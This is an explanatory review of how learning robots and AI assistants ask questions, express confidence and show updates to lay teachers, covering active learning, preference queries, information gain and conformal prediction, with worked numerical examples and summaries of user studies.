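# How learning systems communicate their questions, confidence and updates to lay users

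## What a learner knows and what its user thinks it knows

Some robots and programs keep learning after they reach their users. For example, a factory worker may guide a robot arm through a new job by hand, or a chat assistant may adjust to one person's preferences during a conversation. Most of the people who teach these systems are lay users. They have no training in machine learning or robotics, and they cannot look inside the system (the learner) to check what it has learned, so the learner has to give them some of that information. Research on how learners can do this, and on whether people understand the result, spans robotics, machine learning and psychology.

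*A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a person teaching a robot arm to assemble a chair. The person guides the arm by hand to insert one leg, and repeats this a few times. The arm should then add the other legs unaided, but whether it does depends on what it learned, and the same demonstrations can fit more than one rule. If the seat was in the same spot on the table every time, the arm could have learned to find an empty hole and push the leg in, or to carry the leg to a fixed point above the table and push down. The teacher, who knows what a chair is, assumes it learned to find the hole. If it learned the fixed point instead, it will do well until somebody moves the seat, and then it will press the leg against solid wood.

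Habibian and colleagues describe a gap between what the robot has learned and what the human thinks it has learned. A teacher who overestimates the robot's progress stops too early, and one who underestimates it keeps demonstrating things the robot can already do.

The learner can narrow the gap with three kinds of message. It can ask a question, such as whether the leg belongs in this hole or that one. It can report its confidence, perhaps by marking the hole it rates as 60% likely to be right. It can also show what it updated after the teacher's last correction.

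A query is a question that a learner asks a person in order to learn from the answer. In active learning, the system chooses which questions to ask or which examples to have labelled. According to *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009), the idea is that a learner can reach greater accuracy with fewer labelled examples if it chooses the data it learns from.

A system's confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer being right. A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Nobody can check calibration from a single answer, because it is a property of many answers taken together.

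The terms reward and policy come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. A reward is a number that tells the learner how good an outcome was, for instance 1 for a leg that sits firmly and 0 for a collision. It can come from a formula or a person. A policy is the learner's rule for acting. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lopes and Montesano, 2014) writes it as p(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s, where the state is the learner's situation. The learner looks for the policy with the highest total reward over time, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The policy covers every state, including positions of the seat that never came up in training, so a teacher who has watched fifty attempts has seen only fifty samples of it.

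### The person as an oracle

Active-learning research calls whoever answers the queries the "oracle". Settles gives "a human annotator" as an example. Lopes and Montesano remark that researchers in the field gave no special attention to what the oracle was, so long as its answers were unbiased and consistent.

Researchers had decent reasons to assume that every answer is correct. They wanted to know how few labels a learner needs, and under this assumption any difference between two methods must come from the examples each method selects. The assumption also makes experiments easy to run, because nobody has to be present to answer. The researcher takes a labelled dataset, hides the labels, and reveals one each time the algorithm requests it. Where people did answer, they were often paid labellers who worked through examples over long periods, in jobs such as sorting texts or recognising objects.

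*Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) breaks the idea of an oracle into separate assumptions: each item has a single true label, the oracle gives that label without error, and every question takes the same effort to answer. None of these assumptions holds very well when people answer the questions.

Errors are the easiest failure to measure. Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, hired workers online to label three sets of 3,000 texts, and let them leave a text unlabelled if they were unsure. On average the workers were right about 74% of the time on the topics of news stories, 79% on the subjects of consumer complaints, and 56.5% on the genres of films. They left between 3% and 8% unanswered. Accuracy also varied widely between workers,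 with a standard deviation of nearly 24 points on the films. On 89 of the news stories all ten workers gave a wrong label, so no vote among them could have produced the right one. Asking several people the same question tended to work better than looking for the single best person to ask, which is useful for a company with many annotators but not much help to a kitchen robot with one owner.

These were paid workers, who had more reason to be careful than a lay user trying to build a chair.

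The film genres also show the problem with assuming a single true label. One reader can see a plot summary as a drama and another as a comedy without either being mistaken, so some of the shortfall may not be error. Gruber and colleagues call such plausible differences human label variation, and argue that they carry information a learner could use. The point is stronger for a household robot learning how close to the sofa it should vacuum, because the only reference answer is what this user wants.

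The hundredth question is a greater burden on the user than the first. *A New Vision of Collaborative Active Learning* (2015) lists distraction, boredom and fatigue among the things that change the quality of a person's answers. In a study described in *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014), a robot's constant questions annoyed its teachers and made some of them lose track of what they were teaching. Researchers have long known about these problems, and Settles was already surveying attempts to make active learning practical outside the laboratory in *From Theories to Queries* (2011). Yet Baraka, Idrees and colleagues observe in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* that current algorithms often still treat teachers as static, reliable sources.

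Users also give feedback that means something other than what the algorithm takes it to mean, and more careful answering would not fix this. In one experiment that Amershi and colleagues recount, users could only give a simulated cook rewards, so they rewarded an empty bowl it had not yet touched to get the cook to pick it up. Users may also stay silent on purpose. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) showed 34 people recordings of two robots in training and asked how they would help. Some replies amounted to deliberately leaving the robot alone, to let it become independent or to see whether it had really learned. A learner that records such silence as missing data, or as a reward of zero, misinterprets it.

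An oracle can answer correctly without knowing anything about the learner, but a person's teaching depends heavily on what they believe about it. The chair teacher who is sure that the arm looks for holes will never think to move the seat and demonstrate again, even though that is the one demonstration the arm needs. A better query algorithm can help by requesting that demonstration. But the teacher will choose good demonstrations unprompted only if something corrects their belief about the arm.

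### Implicit and explicit communication

Habibian and colleagues organise their review around three problems: what a robot should communicate about its learning, which interface it should use (a screen, augmented reality, sound or vibration), and how this communication affects the person and the team. They distinguish two routes for the first problem.

In implicit communication, the user draws conclusions from watching the learner behave, without a display. Suppose a robot arm shows two ways of moving a chair leg and asks which is better. Both motions grasp the leg in the same way, but one carries it towards the table and the other away from it. A person who compares them can work out that the arm has learned how to grasp the leg but not where to put it. A user who corrects the arm by hand can likewise learn from whether its next attempt is different. The reviewers point out that these methods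 often aim at efficient learning, and that whatever the user finds out is a side effect.

In explicit communication, the system produces a signal to inform the user. Some methods build the learner from readable parts. For example, a robot that opens doors learns "reach the handle", "turn it" and "pull" as separate steps that a person can inspect. Other methods leave the learning process unchanged and extract a summary afterwards. One such technique searches for critical states, the situations in which departing from the learned policy would reduce future reward the most, and shows the user what the robot would do there. Another fills in sentence templates, so that a user who asks when the robot inspects a part gets a sentence stating the conditions.

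Chat assistants communicate what they know both explicitly and implicitly. An assistant that attaches "about 70% sure" to an answer does so explicitly. If it asks a traveller only which date they want to fly, it communicates implicitly, because the traveller will probably conclude that the rest of the request was clear, which may be false.

Implicit communication needs no extra equipment, but it is ambiguous. Habibian and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that merges sharply in front of another. One viewer infers that the car drives aggressively, while another infers only that it changes lanes a lot. Timing also matters, because if a robot collects a batch of corrections and learns from them all at once, the user cannot tell which correction changed its behavior.

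Showing users what a learner knows also conflicts with the original purpose of active learning, because each query that an efficient learner avoids is one less chance for the user to see what it can and cannot do. Habibian and colleagues raise this only as a potential trade-off, but it seems hard to escape when queries are the teacher's only way to learn about the system.

Explicit signals have their own problem because they are summaries. A learned policy may contain thousands of parameters, which no user wants to see. A system that summarizes the policy through critical states must show few enough for the user to absorb, but enough to represent the policy. Some methods convert a neural network into a decision tree, a flowchart that a person can read. The user may understand the flowchart perfectly and still miss network behavior that it leaves out.

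### Measuring comprehension

Comprehension is how well a user's beliefs about the learner match its actual state. Researchers can't observe these beliefs directly, so they measure things the beliefs should affect.

The most direct test is to show the user a situation, ask what the learner will do in it, and compare the answer with what the learner does. Habibian and colleagues describe a study of this kind by Kenny and others, in which people predicted a robot's next behaviour more accurately after watching short videos of what it had learned. The user has to predict the learner's mistakes as well as its successes, so the choice of test situations matters. If the chair arm succeeds in nine test positions out of ten, a user who always predicts success scores 90% without knowing where it fails. A good test therefore needs many trials with the seat moved.

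Another approach compares perceived with actual performance. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, do this for the timing of learning. They identify when the robot's model changes, which may be never, once after the session, at intervals during it, or at every step, and when the teacher first sees a sign of a change. In three of the 20 published studies they examined, the robot learned continuously during the task and also took in feedback from its teacher. In another, the robot's gaze cues suggested continuous learning although its model never changed, and its teachers still adapted their demonstrations to the robot. One weakness is that Dallas and colleagues inferred the teacher's view from how each system displayed its updates rather than asking the teachers.

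Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, did ask, in a way. Their participants taught a virtual robot the rules of a puzzle by showing it three coloured shapes at a time, and typed a few words about what each example was meant to teach. A language model matched those words to a list of concepts, and the mismatch score for the round was

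1 − (concepts both intended and learned) ÷ (concepts learned)

with a score of 1 if the robot learned nothing. So 0 is perfect agreement. But consider a teacher who means to teach "different shapes and colours" with an example from which the robot learns only the colours. The paper gives this a score of 0.5. The formula gives 0, because the robot learned one concept and the teacher had intended it. To get 0.5 one has to divide by the concepts intended. This is more than a slip of arithmetic, since a score that divides by what the robot learned overlooks the lessons that failed to arrive, and those are the ones a teacher is likely to be wrong about. A study plan, *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners* (2025), proposes a blunter count that does catch them: the number of times the teacher wrongly believes that the learner understands the rule.

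For systems that give answers, researchers can count how many right and wrong answers the user accepts. Overreliance is accepting wrong answers, and underreliance is rejecting right ones. In an invented example, an assistant gives 100 answers, 70 right and 30 wrong. Without a confidence label, users accept 63 of the right answers and 24 of the wrong ones. With a label on each answer, they accept 60 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones.

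| Invented example | No label | With label |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance (wrong answers accepted) | 24 of 30 = 80% | 12 of 30 = 40% |
| Underreliance (right answers rejected) | 7 of 70 = 10% | 10 of 70 ≈ 14% |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 63 + 6 = 69 | 60 + 18 = 78 |

The label halves overreliance and slightly increases underreliance. With it, users accept 12 fewer wrong answers but reject 3 more right ones, so it is worth using unless rejecting a right answer does more than four times as much harm as accepting a wrong one. The 69 correct decisions in the first column are one fewer than a user would have made by accepting every answer without reading it.

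The users have become better at telling good answers from bad, but total acceptance does not show this. It falls from 87 answers to 72, which could be mistaken for lost trust. Calibration would not show it either, since a label of 70% on every one of the 100 answers would be perfectly calibrated but give users no reason to treat any answer differently from the others. People may also reject a wrong answer because they know the subject, which shows nothing about how well they understand the system, so comparing similar users with and without the label is more informative than either column alone.

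Questionnaires are cheap and very common. Habibian and colleagues quote typical items, such as "I could tell what the robot had learned", which users rate by how far they agree. Most studies hand these out after the session, so the answers cannot show how a user's beliefs change as the robot learns. Standard questionnaires also differ in what they measure. In one remote-control task that the review cites, one scale tracked the operators' attention better than their performance, and a different scale tracked performance best.

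More seriously, an item like that measures how sure people are of their beliefs about the robot, not whether those beliefs are true. So the chair teacher who is wrong about the holes would tick "strongly agree".

Richter and colleagues found that what people think they have taught a robot can differ from what it has learned. They split 150 people into three equal groups. The first group received feedback based on the mismatch score and reached 81% of the maximum teaching score. The second heard only whether the robot had learned something and reached 73%, and the third had no such feedback and reached 68%. The first group's lead over the second only just passed a one-sided significance test. The first group also rated itself lowest on having a correct mental model of how the robot learns, at 2.06 out of 5, against 2.24 and 2.28 for the others. The second group agreed more strongly than the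 first that it had taught the robot several concepts, although it had taught fewer.

The paper reports no significance tests for these ratings, and the differences are small enough to be noise. The feedback may have steered people away from bad examples without their understanding why. It may also be that the people who learned most about the robot became most aware of what they didn't understand. The questionnaire cannot distinguish between these explanations, and its results alone would not have indicated that the first group taught best.

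## How a learner chooses what to ask and when

A learner that chooses its own queries has to calculate where the gaps in its knowledge are, such as the chair arm's lack of a demonstration with the seat moved. It scores each possible question by how much it expects to learn from the answer and picks the highest-scoring one. It also has to decide whether even that one is worth interrupting someone for.

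### Uncertainty sampling and query-by-committee

The simplest score is the learner's uncertainty. In uncertainty sampling, the learner predicts the answer to each question on its list and asks the one with the least certain prediction. If the arm estimates a 52% chance that one hole is right for the next leg and a 95% chance that another is, it asks about the first.

With more than two possible answers, "least sure" needs a definition. The learner can look for the lowest probability on its top answer, the smallest gap between its top two, or the highest entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits:

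H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possible answer. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a 90/10 prediction has about 0.47 bits, and a certain prediction has 0. The definitions sometimes lead to different questions. When three options have probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1%, the top two are almost tied, but the entropy (1.07 bits) is lower than when the probabilities are 45%, 27.5% and 27.5% (1.54 bits).

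All of this depends on the learner being uncertain where its predictions could be wrong. An arm that has only the fixed-point explanation will predict success wherever the seat is, so it will never ask about moving the seat. Query-by-committee addresses this by keeping several explanations of the data and looking for cases where their predictions differ.

Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz (2010), in *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, used the method on Simon, a humanoid robot that learned to recognise arrangements of paper shapes. They explain it with a simpler task, learning what "red" means from pieces that vary in colour, shape and size. The teacher shows a small red circle and says it is an example. Seven hypotheses fit: "red", "small", "circle", "small red", "red circle", "small circle" and "small red circle".

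Each piece the learner could ask about then gets one vote per hypothesis, +1 if the piece would count as an example under that hypothesis and −1 if it would not. The best piece to ask about is the one whose average vote is closest to zero.

| Piece to ask about | Votes for | Votes against | Average vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small green circle (one change) | 3 | 4 | −1/7 |
| Large green circle (two changes) | 1 | 6 | −5/7 |
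| Large green square (three changes) | 0 | 7 | −1 |

So the learner asks about a piece that differs in one attribute. Suppose it picks the small green circle and the teacher says no. The learner drops "small", "circle" and "small circle", which all fit that piece, and keeps the four hypotheses that mention red. A yes would have left only the three it dropped. Either answer removes about half the hypotheses, whereas a no to the large green circle, the more likely answer, would have removed only one.

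A large red circle fits two of the four remaining candidates, so either answer rules out two. If the teacher accepts it, "red" and "red circle" are left, and a small red square decides between them.

The learner predicts the label that wins the majority of these votes, and its confidence is the absolute value of the average vote, from 0 for a tie to 1 for a unanimous committee. (The paper defines confidence as the distance from the majority label to the average, which taken literally would give a unanimous committee 0, but it treats 1 as certain.) For the small green circle, confidence was only 1/7 before the teacher answered. This number is not a calibrated probability, because a unanimous committee can be wrong, for instance if "red" meant "red or orange" and no hypothesis allowed for that. Simon expressed its confidence by nodding, shaking its head or shrugging, and whether teachers understood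 these gestures is a separate question.

Neural networks can form committees too. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which a learner trains several models of what a person wants, then asks the person about the pairs of behaviours on which the models disagree most.

### Learning from a choice between two behaviours

Anyone can say correctly whether a piece is red, but how high a robot should carry a cup of coffee is a matter of preference, and few people could state theirs as a number. So the robot shows the person two motions, A and B, and asks which they prefer. It assumes that the person's reward is a weighted sum of features of the motion, such as its height and its distance from the laptop, and tries to learn the weights.

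People sometimes pick the option they like less, especially when the two are close. The usual model of an answer allows for this:

P(A) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

R(A) and R(B) are the rewards of the two motions, and only the difference between them affects which one the person is likely to choose. If the rewards are equal, each motion has a 50% chance of being chosen. The better motion has a 73% chance if its reward is higher by 1, and a 95% chance if it is higher by 3. After each answer, the robot raises the probability of the weights that predicted it and lowers the probability of the rest.

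Information gain measures how much an answer should teach the robot about the weights. It is the robot's uncertainty about the answer, minus the uncertainty that it expects would remain if it already knew the person's weights:

Gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | weights)

Suppose the robot has two equally likely hypotheses about what matters most to a user, height or speed. Here are two questions it might ask.

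| | P(A) if height matters | P(A) if speed matters | Robot's uncertainty | Uncertainty left if it knew the weights | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Question 2 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |

For each question, the robot expects either answer with 50% probability, so uncertainty sampling rates the questions equally. But in question 1 users have no preference, whichever hypothesis is true, so any answer leaves the robot at 50/50. In question 2 users have a clear preference under either hypothesis, and an answer of A raises the probability of the first hypothesis from 50% to 95%.

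### Easy questions

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, noticed that this formula favours questions people can answer confidently, without any extra term for ease. It does so because its second half subtracts the person's own uncertainty about the answer.

The popular criterion before this was volume removal, which selects the question whose answer is expected to rule out the most candidate weights. For two options, the score is 1 − P(A)² − P(B)², with each probability averaged over all the hypotheses. Both questions in the table score 0.5, the maximum. A question that shows the same motion twice also scores 0.5, since the user is equally likely to choose either copy. Bıyık and colleagues prove that such a question is always among the best by this criterion, although its answer cannot teach the robot anything. They argue that volume removal had worked in practice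 because the search for the best question usually got stuck on a different one. Even then, the options could be nearly identical. For example, a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, starting with a range of 0 to 10 metres per second, might ask whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1.

They tested both criteria with 15 people in two simulations, one of driving and one of tossing objects into baskets, and with 12 people on a real robot that reached for things among obstacles. Each participant answered 30 questions in random order, 15 from each method, without knowing which method had produced each question. People rated the information-gain questions easier in all three settings (p < 0.005). In both simulations, they also reported significantly fewer pairs they could not tell apart among the information-gain questions. At the end of the simulations, participants compared two motions, each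 optimised for the reward one of the methods had learned, and on average preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05).

"Easy" here means that the answer model predicts a confident choice. This leaves out other demands on the user, such as the effort of watching two long motions and remembering the first. The model must also correctly predict which differences people can see. *DAPPER* (2025) tests this directly by measuring how often people call two behaviours indistinguishable as the behaviours become more alike, and uses the results to set thresholds for the comparisons it generates.

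Scoring questions also helps little if none of the questions on the list is informative. While the seat stays in its usual place, "find the hole" and "go to the fixed point" produce the same motion, so every comparison the chair arm could show has an information gain of zero. CRED, a method from Tung and colleagues, lets the robot change the scene as well as the motions. It draws several sets of weights from the robot's current beliefs and computes the best motion for each set, assuming that set is correct. It then searches over simulated layouts for the pair of motions with the highest information gain.

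In the CRED study, 25 people answered six questions per task with each of three methods. The researchers told them what to prefer, for example that a robot should not carry coffee over electronics, so that the true reward was known. On the tabletop task, the learned reward had a median correlation with the true one of 0.97 with CRED, 0.75 with random motions in random scenes, and 0.51 with motions based on the robot's average belief, though the difference between CRED and the random method was not significant. On a delivery task the figures were 0.78, 0.57 and 0.38. Participants also found CRED's comparisons easier, giving them a median rating of 6 out of 7, against 4.5 and 5 for the other methods. The study shows that people can answer questions about imagined scenes, but following an instruction to protect electronics is probably simpler than judging by one's own preferences when they are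 only half formed.

### Questions that reveal what the robot has learned

An informative question can still mislead the person who answers it about what the learner knows. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) gives the example of a robot that puts away dishes. It has learned where to stack them but not how high to carry them. The most informative question might compare a low motion that stacks the dishes with a high one that doesn't. The user's answer will show the robot how high to carry the dishes, but the user will conclude that the robot is still confused about stacking.

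To avoid this, the robot needs a model of what people infer from its questions. Habibian and colleagues summarise the robot's learning in two sets of numbers: the features of the motion it would perform now, and how much each of those features varies across the rewards it still considers possible. They assume that people expect a question to resemble this summary. The closer the average and spread of the features in a question are to the robot's own, the more likely it seems that a robot in that state would ask it:

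P(question | what the robot has learned) ∝ exp(−distance²)

Suppose the robot is certain that the distance to the stack should be 0, and expects a height of 0.5 with a spread of 0.3. Two motions that both reach the stack, at heights of 0.2 and 0.8, match these beliefs exactly, so their relative likelihood is 1. If one of them misses the stack by 1 unit, the average and the spread of the distance to the stack both rise to 0.5, and the relative likelihood falls to exp(−0.5), or about 0.61. A person who sees this second pair has reason to doubt that the robot has learned where the dishes go.

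Choosing questions only to be revealing does not work either. The robot might show two motions that both stack the dishes while their heights go up and down. That conveys its doubt about height, but if the average heights are the same the answer teaches it nothing. So the method maximises a sum:

Score = information gain + λ × (probability the person gives to the robot's true state)

The designer sets λ, which controls how much weight the robot gives to being understood. As answers accumulate, the robot has less left to learn, so the first term shrinks towards zero and the questions become demonstrations of what the robot has learned.

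Habibian and colleagues first tested whether people infer a robot's confidence from its questions. Fifty people online watched videos of purely revealing questions and rated how sure the robot seemed about each of three preferences. They correctly identified which preferences it was unsure of, whether there were one or two (p < .001). In a second survey of 50 people, a robot that covered all the preferences in each question did as well as one that covered them one at a time.

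They then compared the combined score with information gain alone on a real robot arm. Ten people taught it three tasks with each method, answering eight questions each time. The participants found the combined method's questions easier, more revealing and better focused (all p < .01), but saw no significant difference in the behaviour the robot learned. The statistics for these ratings have 78 degrees of freedom, which suggests the analysis treated about 80 ratings from ten people as independent, so the p-values are probably too small.

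A follow-up with ten new people is more convincing because it measured what they did. In a sorting task, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. After twelve questions chosen only for how informative they were, participants were unsure about everything, even the preferences the robot had learned. With the combined method, they correctly identified the choice of cup as what the robot hadn't learned. In a stacking task, participants could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready. It was usually ready after two to four questions. With purely informative questions, they never felt confident enough to stop, so they answered all twelve. With the combined method, they stopped after about six.

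In these experiments, keeping the user informed did not slow learning much. Simulated robots learned about as fast with the combined score, though a study of ten people could easily miss a modest slowdown.

A robot can also tell the person what it is unsure about. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot first learns from a person's demonstrations. People usually demonstrate some features carefully and neglect others. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may keep the cup upright every time but pay little attention to how close it passes to people. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it inferred about the neglected ones, and sets the weight of irrelevant objects near zero. Most of its remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features, so when it chooses questions with the usual information-gain formula, it asks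 about those. Before it asks, the robot names the feature and asks the person to focus on it.

Twelve people tried all four combinations of two changes, the corrected starting beliefs and the explanation, each present or absent. Both changes improved the reward that the robot recovered after ten questions (p < 0.001 for each), and they helped more together than separately. Explanations also made questions easier to answer (p = 0.002), made their purpose clearer (p = 0.026) and lowered reported workload. But when participants ranked the four versions, they did not clearly prefer those with explanations, and explanations did not make them feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn.

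One reason may be that the explanation narrows the question too much. If people consider only the distance to a bystander, the robot can't learn from their answers how to weigh that distance against keeping the cup upright. In simulations with one neglected feature, performance with explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature, and another liked being the one to balance the features. The researchers also gave the robot a correct diagnosis of what the demonstrations had neglected, so the study does not show what happens when the robot directs people's attention to the wrong thing.

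### When a question is worth the interruption

The most common rule for when to ask is a confidence threshold. Suppose that a misplaced chair leg costs the user ten minutes and a question costs one. If the arm is right with probability p, acting without asking costs 10 × (1 − p) minutes on average, so it should ask whenever p is below 0.9. More generally, it should ask when

p < 1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of a mistake)

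This assumes that the arm's probabilities are calibrated and that the user always answers correctly.

For robots that learn from choices, Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from the information gain of each question and stop when even the best question scores below zero. They prove that stopping there is safe, because successive answers overlap in what they teach and the robot cannot expect later questions to score better. The difficulty is that somebody has to decide how many bits a minute of the user's time is worth. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) uses a rougher test, in which the robot asks a question when the entropy of its beliefs about the person's goal exceeds a penalty for interrupting. Since entropy is the most uncertainty that a perfect answer could remove, this robot may interrupt even when none of its available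 questions would help much.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) splits the burden of a question into separate penalties for each period that a task waits, each search the agent makes by itself, each notification sent to the person, and each answer the person gives. If the agent finds the answer while its question is still in the queue, it can withdraw the question, so the person has to deal only with the notification.

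The timing of a question matters too. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) describes an experiment in which Bailey and others interrupted people at a computer either during a task or at a natural break. Interruptions in the middle of a task led to slower work, more errors and more anxiety.

A robot that asks no questions also burdens the user, who has to keep checking for gaps in what it knows. In *EgoAsk* (2026), people taught a household robot about personal belongings, either by leading the session themselves or by answering the robot's questions. Overall workload was about the same, at 3.13 when people led and 3.01 and 3.09 in the two versions where the robot asked. But in both of those versions, people felt less need to watch for things they had forgotten to mention.

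### Conformal prediction

A threshold of 0.9 is only as reliable as the probabilities it is applied to, and language models are often confident when they are wrong. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) instead sets the threshold from the model's past performance. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that gives a set of answers instead of one and guarantees how often the set contains the right answer.

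In one example, a user tells a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. A language model writes four possible next steps, the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the model gives each a probability. The robot discards every option whose probability is below a cut-off. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If more than one is left, it shows them to the user and asks which is right.

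The cut-off comes from a calibration set of N earlier situations in which a person has marked the correct option. For each situation, the program computes a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct option, so worse predictions score higher. The designer chooses an acceptable failure rate ε. The program then sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. If this score is q̂, the cut-off is 1 − q̂.

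Take an invented case with nine earlier situations and an acceptable failure rate of 20%. The model gave the correct options these probabilities:

0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30, 0.10

The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth-lowest score is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70, so the robot keeps every option whose probability is at least 0.30.

| New request | Model's probabilities | Options kept | What the robot does |
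|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl in the microwave | plastic 0.55, metal 0.35, three others 0.10 in total | 2 | Asks which bowl |
| Apple in the drawer | top option 0.80, four others 0.20 in total | 1 | Acts |
| Sponge in a bin | top option 0.45, four others below 0.15 each | 1 | Acts |

The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new request comes from the same source as the nine old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places among them. It therefore has at least an 80% chance of being no higher than the eighth-lowest old score, in which case the correct option stays in the set. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, but with a worse model the system leaves more options in the set and asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced their main model with GPT-3.5 on a kitchen task, the system still met its target but needed help in 86% of cases,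 up from 67%.

In the last row of the table, the robot acts on an option that it gives less than a 50% chance of being right. This can happen under the guarantee because the 80% is an average over all requests. The robot could be right nearly every time with bowls and wrong half the time with bins, so the average would do little to reassure a user who cares mostly about bins.

The experiments also show how much help a robot can need to reach a target success rate. In one, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, only some of which it knew. Without help it completed 38% of trials. With conformal prediction and a target of 75%, it completed 74%, but it asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. With a simpler rule, which adds options until their probabilities sum to a fixed total, the robot had a similar success rate but asked at 72% of steps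 and in every trial. Conformal prediction therefore reduced the number of questions, but someone still had to be available to answer them in almost every trial.

With lay users, the assumptions about people are harder to meet. The guarantee requires the person helping to pick the correct option whenever it is on the list, and the experiments assumed this. Earlier work made the same assumption of a perfect oracle. The robot also needs its calibration set before it can guarantee anything. The researchers used 400 labelled examples, which took them about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones. They suggest that a home robot could collect these from its owner, but that would be a lot of work for someone who has just bought it.

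Later work tries to reduce the number of questions or to correct the assumptions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model so that fewer options pass the cut-off and the robot needs less help. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that the argument about ranks is less plausible when a task has many steps, since each action changes the situations that come next. Ren and colleagues had handled this by calibrating on whole sequences and using the worst step in each. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) goes further and tunes the threshold on complete attempts at a task, measuring whether the robot finishes the job rather than whether each movement was the expected one.

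Ren and colleagues also assumed that the robot can do whatever the person chooses. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) drop this assumption in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*. Their robot samples ten possible movements, predicts how each would turn out, and has a model describe the outcomes in words. Conformal prediction then selects among the descriptions and "none of the above". If one movement survives, the robot acts. If several options survive, it asks what the user meant. If only "none of the above" survives, it asks the person to take over and guide it, and learns from the correction. Suppose a user asks the robot to put a table leg into the hole on their "dominant-hand side", and every sampled movement goes to the right. Unless the model allows for the possibility that the user is left-handed, it will choose the right-hand hole with great confidence.

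Yuan and colleagues measured the share of each attempt that needed human help, counting a spoken question as one step of help. For inserting the table leg, the figure was 5%, compared with 6% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 26% when the robot requested help whenever a committee of its own control networks gave conflicting outputs. For putting a cup in a bin, the figures were 6%, 10% and 16%, respectively. The committee did badly because there are many good ways to grasp a cup, so the networks could output different movements that would all have worked.

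## Kinds of question and how easily people answer them

Once a learner has found a gap in its knowledge, it has to turn it into a question that a person can answer. The chair-building arm that has never seen the seat moved could try inserting a leg with the seat in a new place and ask whether it did so correctly. It could also ask the teacher to guide it through inserting the leg there, or ask whether the seat's position matters. These questions address the same gap, but they require different work from the teacher and give the arm different information.

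### Label, demonstration and feature queries

Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, distinguish label, demonstration and feature queries. Georgia Tech (2012), where they did the work, gave an example of each for a robot learning to pour salt.

| Query | Example | What the teacher does | What the robot gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | "Can I pour salt like this?" | Watches a movement and says yes or no | A verdict on that movement |
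| Demonstration | "Can you show me how to pour salt from here?" | Guides the arm from a position the robot chose | One more movement that works |
| Feature | "Can I pour salt from any height?" | Answers about one aspect of the task | A rule that covers many movements |

A yes to a label query gives the robot another good example. A no is harder to use because it doesn't show which part of the movement was wrong. The robot can make the whole movement less likely in its model, but that also penalises the correct parts. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that the robot could perform one segment at a time and ask after each whether the movement is correct so far.

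With a demonstration query, the robot chooses only the conditions, such as where its hand starts, and the teacher demonstrates the rest. The robot has less control over what it learns, but it gets a complete example.

Feature queries came from text classification. A program can ask whether a particular word is a strong sign of spam, instead of having someone read and label hundreds of emails. This works because people know what words mean, but a robot may represent its task in terms its teacher doesn't understand.

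### What people ask when they are the learners

Cakmak and Thomaz put 12 people in the robot's position to see which questions people ask naturally. Each participant learned four abstract versions of household tasks, designed so that prior knowledge would not help. For example, making a sandwich became stacking coloured circles in layers. Participants watched two recorded demonstrations of each task, asked the experimenter questions about it, and then performed it with the objects in a new arrangement.

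Participants asked roughly 41 questions each, of which 82% were feature queries, 14% label queries and 4% demonstration queries. Most of the feature queries asked whether a feature mattered at all, whether it had to have a certain value, or whether it could have one. Only 10% were open, asking what values were allowed.

Of all the questions, 81% had a yes/no form, and 62% involved handling or pointing at objects. Handling or pointing was more common in tasks that depended on how to move (74% of questions) than in those that depended on the final arrangement (46%). One person showed several ways of holding a block while asking whether the grip mattered.

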